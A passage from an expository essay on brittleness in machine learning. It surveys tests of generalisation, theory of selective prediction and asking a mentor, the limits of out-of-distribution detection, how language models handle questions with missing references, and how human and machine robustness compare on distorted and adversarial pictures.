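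Lee's explanation fits the pattern of progress better than a general appeal to scale, because the largest gains have come where training closely matches use. But a perfect simulation is not enough to remove sharp edges. KataGo trained under exactly the rules it would play by, and it still lost to opponents trained to beat it. Training has to match use in the situations it covers as well as in the rules. Training in an imperfect simulation can still succeed, since Goddard and colleagues' networks handled rules that their training never included.

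### Edges that vanished, moved or stayed

Models no longer struggle with basic arithmetic in ordinary use. Agents at OpenAI now complete some research tasks that they would have failed in March, but they still fail more than half of those that take a person two to four hours. Inconsistency between runs and sensitivity to rewording have mostly persisted, at least up to the models of mid-2026, although Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest models handle rewording modestly better.

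These differences count against the forecast that failures only ever move, since basic arithmetic would then still cause trouble somewhere that ordinary users would notice. They also count against the forecast that scale removes every edge at a similar rate, because consistency should then have improved along with accuracy. A few years of results can't establish the practical claim. The comparative claim has better support, since a capable person who has completed a task seldom fails because somebody rephrases the request.

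### Separating coverage from generalisation

The most direct test is to leave a whole kind of task out of training and widen everything else. Suppose a developer removes all spreadsheet work, then trains three models on 10, 100 and 1,000 other kinds of office task, with the same total number of examples. If their success on spreadsheets climbs from 10% to 40% to 80%, the models have learned something from the variety that carries over. If it stays near 10% until the developer adds spreadsheets, and then jumps, the earlier gains came from coverage. Goddard and colleagues ran a small version of this test, and Mayilvahanan's group ran one with pictures. The main difficulty is deciding how much to remove. In these studies, deleting close copies and deleting an entire style gave quite different impressions of the same kind of model.

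Only developers can do this with the largest models, because outsiders do not control the training data. Outsiders can instead invent tasks that did not exist during training. ARC-AGI-3 puts agents into games they have never played and measures how efficiently they learn the rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, although the two had tied for first place on an index of coding ability. Models that are equally good at well-practised work can evidently differ in how well they learn something new. The test will become less informative if developers start training on similar games, so its designers would have to keep inventing different ones.

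An easier test is to repair one failure and check whether similar failures are also fixed. Someone could add to Bhatia's training data only boards that are one move from the solution, then test the model on boards five, ten and 20 moves away. If the model then solved all of them, it would have learned to play from whatever board it is given. If it improved only on one-move boards, the developer would have to find and fix each gap separately. A language model that fails on one wording of a request could be tested the same way, using new wordings written after the repair.

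## Whether a system can recognise unfamiliar situations and adapt to them

Developers can repair only the faults that somebody has found. To cope with the remaining faults, a system would have to recognise when it cannot handle a situation, and then decline to answer, ask for help or learn what to do on the spot. A system that did this reliably would not be brittle in the narrow sense, even if there were many situations it could not handle.

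### Answering fewer cases to make fewer mistakes

In selective prediction, a model may abstain from some cases. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gets 1,000 photographs, of which 600 are sharp, 300 are dim and 100 are nearly dark. It misclassifies 1% of the sharp ones, 10% of the dim ones and 40% of the nearly dark ones.

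| Photographs it answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 76 | 7.6% |
| Sharp and dim | 90% | 36 | 4.0% |
| Sharp only | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

Refusing the dim photographs prevents 30 mistakes but gives up 270 right answers, so it makes sense only if a mistake does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

This works because darkness predicts error well. Suppose we add 50 sharp photographs with yellow corners, and the classifier has learned the swapping rule and gets them all wrong. Its error rate is 12% if it answers everything and still 8.6% if it answers only the sharp photographs, because it is as confident about the yellow corners as about the red ones.

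In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) found that SelectiveNet, a leading method of selective prediction at the time, coped with some unfamiliar inputs but not others. They trained it on handwritten lower-case letters. When they mixed in capitals, it refused to classify 46% of the cases and had an error rate of only 0.8%. They then tested it on thousands of near-copies of a few letters that another classifier had misread. It refused 24% of these, compared with 21% of ordinary letters, and its reported error rate was 77%.

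### A guarantee against any shift

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a learner can do much better if it sees the test cases, without their labels, before it decides which to refuse. Their algorithm first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then looks for another candidate rule that agrees with the classifier on every training case but disagrees with it on many test cases, and refuses the cases where the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a fraction ε of the test cases. The true rule is also a candidate that fits the training data, so the classifier's remaining answers can be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test cases.

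If the classifier has learned the plain rule for cats and dogs, the search will find the swapping rule and reject every photograph with a yellow corner. The classifier might have labelled all of them correctly, but nothing in its data could show that.

With n labelled training cases and n unlabelled test cases, the algorithm can achieve roughly

ε = √(2d log₂(2n) / n)

where d, the VC dimension, measures how varied the candidate rules are. With high probability, the same ε also limits the share of ordinary cases, those from the training distribution, that the learner refuses. If d is 10 and n is a million, both limits are about 2%. They hold even if an adversary chooses the test cases after studying the classifier.

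The theorem sets no fixed limit on how many unfamiliar cases the learner refuses. If 5% of the photographs have yellow corners, the learner refuses at most about 7% of all photographs, but if they all have yellow corners, it may refuse every one. The theorem also assumes that the right answer for each input never changes and that some candidate rule makes no errors. If the best rule errs on 2% of cases in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rate of refusing ordinary cases will both stay below 5%.

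The learner also needs the batch of unlabelled test examples, which *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes as provably necessary. A service that screens uploaded pictures can wait for a day's batch, and may detect that someone has sent the same odd picture 3,000 times, but a car approaching a row of cones has to respond immediately.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposes checking a whole batch of new inputs before relying on the model. If the check accepts the batch, the model's error on it is very probably low. The check very probably accepts inputs that have the same distribution as in training, but it may reject a batch whose distribution has changed even if the change is harmless.

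Suppose a blood test has a single cut-off, and training shows that it lies between 690 and 710. At a new hospital, a check can count the patients with readings in that range. If they make up 0.5% of the total, the model misclassifies at most 0.5% of all patients, however much the others differ from those in training. If they make up 30%, the check rejects the batch.

Klivans and colleagues have fast checks only when the rule is fairly simple, such as a small decision tree, and the training inputs follow a known, tidy distribution. For some other kinds of rule, checking is far harder than learning. With 100 yes-or-no features, and ignoring constants in the exponents, learning takes about 2^10 steps and checking takes about 2^100. When no rule is perfect, the guarantee also depends on the joint error, as Ben-David and colleagues' bound does.

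### Asking a mentor

A system that has to act in an unfamiliar situation may make a mistake it cannot undo. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Trial and error would not help, because a wrong choice is permanent, but a mentor who knows the answer could.

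Sometimes an agent can avoid every mistake by asking only a few questions. Suppose it must close a valve whenever the pressure is above a limit it does not know. It asks whether a reading is safe only when the reading falls between the highest it knows to be safe and the lowest it knows to be dangerous. If the readings are spread evenly and independently over the whole range, it will typically ask about 30 questions in a million readings and never make a mistake. But if an opponent always sets the pressure inside that gap, the agent has to ask every time.

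A system also has to keep asking for help if each answer reveals too little about other situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor it asks never would. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, and a wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation. It will act wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

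The positive theorem adds two assumptions. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, and an action the mentor took in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks the mentor for help whenever the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the period gets longer, both the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help and the total added risk of catastrophe approach zero.

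The 2025 paper extends this to agents that seek reward in a world with irreversible changes. Over T decisions, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the guarantee for a million decisions is:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of decisions that may need a question |
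|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, it would take about 10^22 decisions to bring the share down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues call this growth "only barely sublinear" and expect that starting with existing data would help considerably. They also note that their agent must measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which is much like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor, and mentors can be wrong, as when a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus.

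### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of similarity. It keeps many models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as evidence arrives. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It defers to a mentor when every plan might bring no reward, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

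Consider any event that has never happened, such as an explosion. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly, except that an explosion ends all reward forever. Until there is an explosion, no observation can count against this model any more than against the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and a plan that causes an explosion looks worthless. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most

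(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model and c is how probable the explosion model is relative to it. The designers do not have to describe the event, or even know of it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires models that cover all but one part in 100 billion of the total probability. The agent's models must also include the true world, and nobody could compute its decisions in a realistic setting. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring to the mentor approaches zero, but there is no limit on how long either takes.

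Leike and Hutter's AIXI never left its routine because it held a similar belief about doing so. This agent can leave its routine by learning from new things its mentor does. But it is cautious about anything unprecedented, whether a cure or an explosion.

### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure

Most of these methods depend on out-of-distribution detection, which means telling unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in several settings no method can learn to do this, though they add that some of the proofs' conditions may not hold in practice. One obstacle is that old and new sources can both produce the same case, which a detector has to treat the same way whichever source it came from. This overlap need not matter much for brittleness, since the learner has some experience of such cases.

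*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detecting unfamiliar cases can be unlearnable even when the sources of familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap, and extends the no-free-lunch theorem to detectors. It also finds settings in which a detector can learn, but only if the number of examples it needs may depend on the sources involved. In those settings, a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar cases will be like cannot tell in advance how many examples are enough.

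*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that practical detectors have a more basic fault. Most reuse a classifier trained only on familiar classes, and measure either how far an input's features are from those seen in training or how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measure shows whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. For example, a network that has learned only what separates cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat.

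Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. When a standard detector compared a dog with a familiar picture, it rated the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them. On larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar picture made detection of other kinds worse. They also found that larger models and more data did not remove the underlying problem.

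Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would not identify a model's mistakes, because unfamiliar cases can be easy and familiar ones hard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a model errs on ten of those and on 27 of the familiar ones. If it refused every unfamiliar case, it would give up 90 right answers, and its error rate on the cases it still answered would be 3.0%, only slightly below the original 3.7%.

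### Whether language models know when they are wrong

In May 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested five language models whose weights anyone can download (*Wrong with Confidence*, 2026). They asked 142 factual questions both in full and with the key reference missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| Outcome | Complete question | Reference missing |
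|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models evidently detected the missing reference some of the time. With the reference removed, they gave many fewer right answers, but the share of questions they got wrong did not increase, because they responded to a third of the questions with a request for clarification. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Their answers rarely mentioned that anything was missing or stated what they had assumed.

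Hedging was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Discarding every hedged answer would therefore have removed about 17% of the answers and lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. Sadi and colleagues also measured only the doubts that models express unprompted, which may understate what they can detect. Kalai and colleagues propose that a model decline to answer when two answers disagree. This can reveal some of the uncertainty that a model does not state, but it cannot catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

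### Learning after deployment

A system that recognises an unfamiliar situation might also learn from it. In continual learning, a model keeps training on new data after its release. In test-time training, the model adjusts its parameters for each new case or batch before answering, often by training on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in a hidden part of a picture.

How much adaptation can help depends on whether the system receives the correct answers in the new setting. If it does, adaptation can be fast. The universal predictor recovers quickly when a pattern changes, and Kostin and colleagues' learner can adapt using few labelled examples from the new setting. Without labels, a model can still learn how a new camera renders colour, but it can't learn whether the patients at Ben-David and colleagues' second hospital are all healthy or all ill.

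Adaptation can also cause failures that a fixed model would not have. A classifier that treats its own guesses as correct labels will train itself to repeat them, so if it has learned the swapping rule, every yellow corner will strengthen the mistake. A network also uses the same settings for many tasks, so training on data from a month of floods can worsen its performance on dry roads, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Whoever controls the incoming data can also teach the system something harmful. Fixed programs can be exploited too, as KataGo was when the same trick kept beating it.

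Continual updates also make testing harder. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that developers must test a model again after retraining it, so a model that changes nightly would need new tests every day. Waymo's school-bus fault followed a software release that engineers had prepared. Engineers would have less chance to catch a fault in an update that a car made on its own.

### Whether graceful failure is easier to guarantee

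Guaranteeing that a system avoids unflagged mistakes is easier than guaranteeing that it answers correctly. At Ben-David and colleagues' second hospital, a learner that must answer every case may be badly wrong, but one that is allowed to refuse can keep its errors low by refusing all the new patients. It cannot keep both errors and refusals low there, so it avoids wrong answers by leaving many patients without an answer.

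Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after a refusal. A diagnostic program can pass a scan to a doctor, but a car that refuses to continue in a freeway lane has to stop somewhere, which can be dangerous. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways was a safer kind of refusal, but the company made that decision for a whole class of roads after its cars had failed to refuse in individual cases.

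These theorems weaken the practical claim but do not refute it. They show that a system can avoid silent failures in unfamiliar situations if it has a batch of cases to compare, a reliable mentor or a good measure of similarity. Current detectors and language models do not reliably provide such a measure, and many systems have to act before a batch is available.

A practical test would use hospitals, cities or kinds of task that the developers had not used to train the system or to decide when it should refuse to answer. Suppose a diagnostic program answers 95% of cases at its old hospitals and gets 1% of those answers wrong. At a new hospital, it has failed gracefully if it answers only 60% of cases but still gets 1% of those answers wrong, and it is brittle if it answers 95% and gets 20% wrong. A good result at one hospital could be luck, so it would have to hold at many, including some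 with equipment or diseases new to the program. Doctors could then supply the answers to the refused cases. The program would also have adapted if refusals fell from 40% to 10% over the following months while the error rate stayed near 1% at both the old hospitals and the new one.

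## Whether human beings are a counterexample

People learn from finite experience, yet they seem to cope well with situations they have never met. Some researchers conclude that brittleness must be avoidable, since one kind of finite learner has already avoided it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call this reasoning an existence proof. For example, researchers expected that a program could recognise objects before any program did, because brains do. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, similarly argue that robust recognition in unfamiliar conditions must be possible in principle, because someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival.

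The argument requires that people start with little built in, that they are robust, and that their robustness is general. It also requires that a machine could do what a brain does, which Landgrebe and Smith deny.

### What people inherit

Children learn to recognise objects from few labelled examples. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares them with a program that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million examples. To get that many in a year, a child would have to hear an answer about every three seconds, day and night. Children also see many things that nobody labels, and they may have a better way of learning from those.

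Zador doubts that this is the whole explanation, because many animals have almost no time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. People may spend longer learning than any other animal, but they also inherit a lot. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and only later learn which face belongs to whom.

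The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about three billion letters, which hold at most about six billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome must therefore encode rules for wiring the brain, a restriction Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* treats evolution as an outer loop of learning and each animal's own learning as an inner loop, and suggests that the bottleneck between them favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse and adapt. If so, people inherit something like universal induction's preference for short programs, but adjusted to life on Earth.

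Evolution also needed a bias to start from. In Ebtekar and colleagues' toy model, selection did not help creatures handle new inputs if the first population had every rule in equal numbers. Selection could greatly amplify a slight initial bias, though it could not create one. Suppose that one creature in a million starts with the rule that survival requires, which is that the output equals the input, and the others have rules drawn evenly from all the possibilities. Each new input kills about 18 in 19 of the others. After six different inputs, about 98% of the survivors have the right rule, so about 98% will also survive the seventh.

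People therefore don't refute the no-free-lunch theorems. If the rule for survival changed on the seventh day, almost all of these well-adapted creatures would die. But people are still an existence proof even if they start with a lot, because evolution was finite too. Ebtekar and colleagues think it implausible that our microbial ancestors "knew" much. Finite experience, together with whatever bias chemistry supplied, was enough to produce learners that suit this world. An engineer could try to copy that bias or find another that works as well.

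Survivorship bias is also a problem. Creatures that met a hazard they could not handle left few descendants, so any living species will look well prepared for the hazards of its past. Its survival is much weaker evidence that it could handle hazards none of its ancestors faced.

### People and networks on distorted pictures

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues tested people and three neural networks on photographs altered in 12 ways, including noise, blur and rotation. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the viewer chose among 16 categories, such as dog or car. Across 82,880 trials, people did better than the networks on nearly every distortion. When the noise was strong, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

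The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. These networks were more accurate than people on the distortions they were trained on, but the improvement often did not carry over to other distortions. Networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise were right only 11% to 14% of the time on that noise, where guessing would give about 6%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. To a person, the missing noise looks much like another kind that these networks had learned to handle.

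The gap between human and machine vision narrowed quickly. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and the best models matched or beat people on most of them. More training data helped more than any new design, and one model learned from 940 million pictures instead of the usual million or so. Training against adversarial examples made networks worse at ordinary distortions. For the networks with the most such training, turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

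Huge collections of pictures from the internet already include blurred and noisy ones, so the newer models may simply have practised on the test. To rule this out, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. "Mosaic", for example, replaces each small tile of a photograph with another picture of a similar colour. They also let people look for 2.5 seconds, which removes the objection that a fifth of a second is too short. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over five levels of difficulty:

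| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Broken vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Overlaid scraps of other pictures | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, and the average person 47.0%. A version of ResNet-50, an older network, averaged 19.9%. Most of the models had trained on ImageNet, the source of the photographs, which may have helped them. But GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, also beat the average person, with 54.1%. The models probably did so well on covered pictures by using bits of background that people ignore. Using background this way is a real ability, but it could also mislead the models, as grass misleads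 a network trained to recognize cows.

People are still far better than models at seeing a whole in scattered parts. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that handle both pictures and text on 12 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a phrase hidden in a landscape or a famous face in an abstract portrait. The best model averaged 29.7%, while seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of the puzzles. People found 88.6% of the hidden English phrases, and the best model found 17.5%. The models' results also varied much more across kinds of puzzle, with every model scoring below 10% on at least half of them, while people scored at least 37% on every kind. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.5 did worse overall than GPT-5.1.

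The choice of puzzles favoured people, because the researchers removed any picture whose hidden content people could not recognise but did not do the same for the models. A benchmark of pictures that models can read and people cannot would give the opposite result. The results for animals drawn in sparse black and white patches hint at this, since the best model recognised 88.2% of them and people 71.4%. But when three of the models and two of the people answered the same 60 questions, the models scored between 18% and 30% and the people averaged 67%, so the gap is not just an effect of how the researchers asked the questions.

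### Altered pictures that sway people

An attacker can use a network's settings to find picture changes that cause mistakes, but cannot do the same with a brain. Elsayed and colleagues instead designed changes that fooled ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra layer that imitates the blur of the human eye. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse when the pictures were altered. Poor picture quality does not fully explain this, since 22 of the 35 also did worse with the designed change than with the same change added upside down. The changes also influenced which wrong answer people gave when neither of the two choices was right. With unlimited time, though, people generally saw what the original picture showed.

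Even unlimited time does not remove the influence completely. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of one photograph, each with a different subtle change, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that networks also scored as more cat-like, but only about three to seven percentage points more often than chance. Few would have called either picture a cat unprompted.

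Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used adversarially trained networks to design image changes that averaged roughly 8% of the brightness range per pixel. People put the changed images in a different category from the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category out of nine, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks had almost no effect on people.

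To compare people and networks fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested each change on a second network of the same type as the one used to design it. Changes had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled the second network. This gap is far smaller than the one between people and ordinary networks, and it may still exaggerate human robustness, because the changes were designed using a network as a stand-in for a brain.

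It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. If a change adds enough turtle-like detail to a photograph of a dog, "turtle" may be a reasonable answer, and human judgement is our only standard for what such a picture shows. The experiment does show that human perception has sharp boundaries close to ordinary photographs, which random changes of the same size would almost never reveal.

### Whether human abilities are general

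People may be robust mainly at tasks that mattered to their ancestors. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialised, and that we think it general only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Walking is easy for us and hard for machines. Chess had no bearing on our ancestors' survival, and it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best human player ever.

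Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk say the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They consider brains general in the same sense as computers, because a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

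Hassabis and Musk's point does little to support the existence proof, because "enough data" may be more than any finite life provides. But the reply also proves less than it seems to, because almost all possible problems have no pattern for anyone to learn.

Being bad at chess is not brittleness either, because a beginner plays badly from the start, and usually knows it, rather than collapsing suddenly after a run of good play. Specialisation does weaken the existence proof, however. If people recognise objects in confetti because they inherited a good visual system, their success is weak evidence that a learner could be as robust at a task for which it inherited nothing. Driving is some evidence that it could, since people did not evolve to drive but learn to in a few months, though they rely on inherited vision and a sense of movement.

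### What the comparison implies for machines

Half of the comparative claim is that machines fail more sharply than people, and the evidence no longer shows this for distorted photographs. The gap looked fundamental in 2018, but by 2025 it had closed or reversed on many distortions, including some that the models had probably never seen. Large gaps remain elsewhere in vision, as with the hidden phrases, and no one has a neutral way to decide which kinds of picture should count in the comparison.

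People have no defined training distribution, which is part of the difficulty. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how unusual a distortion is by how much it lowers human accuracy. On this scale, models typically beat people on the easiest pictures, but people often do better on heavily blurred ones. The scale makes comparisons between distortions fairer, but a change that people barely notice counts as mild even if it ruins a network's performance.

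The evidence on predictability, the other half of the claim, is stronger. Researchers measure whether two viewers fail on the same pictures with a score called error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two viewers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pictures by chance, so agreement on 84% would give a score of 0.5. Li and colleagues found scores no higher than about 0.45 between models and people, even for models that were more accurate than people. Xu and colleagues found that people agree with one another about which pictures are hard more than any model agrees with people. A supervisor can therefore predict a colleague's mistakes better than a model's. Most of the models tested in 2021 also tended to make the same mistakes as one another,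 so a second model may be a poor check on the first.

People may be able to learn how machines fail. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to a wide range of deceptive images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, reporting that agreement between people and machines dropped to near chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

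These experiments mostly recorded people's answers, not their confidence, so they provide little evidence on whether people get better warning of their own failures than models do. Elsayed and colleagues' response times offer an ambiguous hint. People tended to take longer to answer when pictures were altered, which suggests doubt, but the difference was clear in only two comparisons. In trials where neither available answer was right, however, the altered pictures swayed people most when they answered quickly. A better test would collect confidence ratings from people and models on the same new distortions at each level of difficulty. If people's confidence fell along with their accuracy while the models' stayed high, the models would be more brittle, even on distortions where they gave more right answers than people did.
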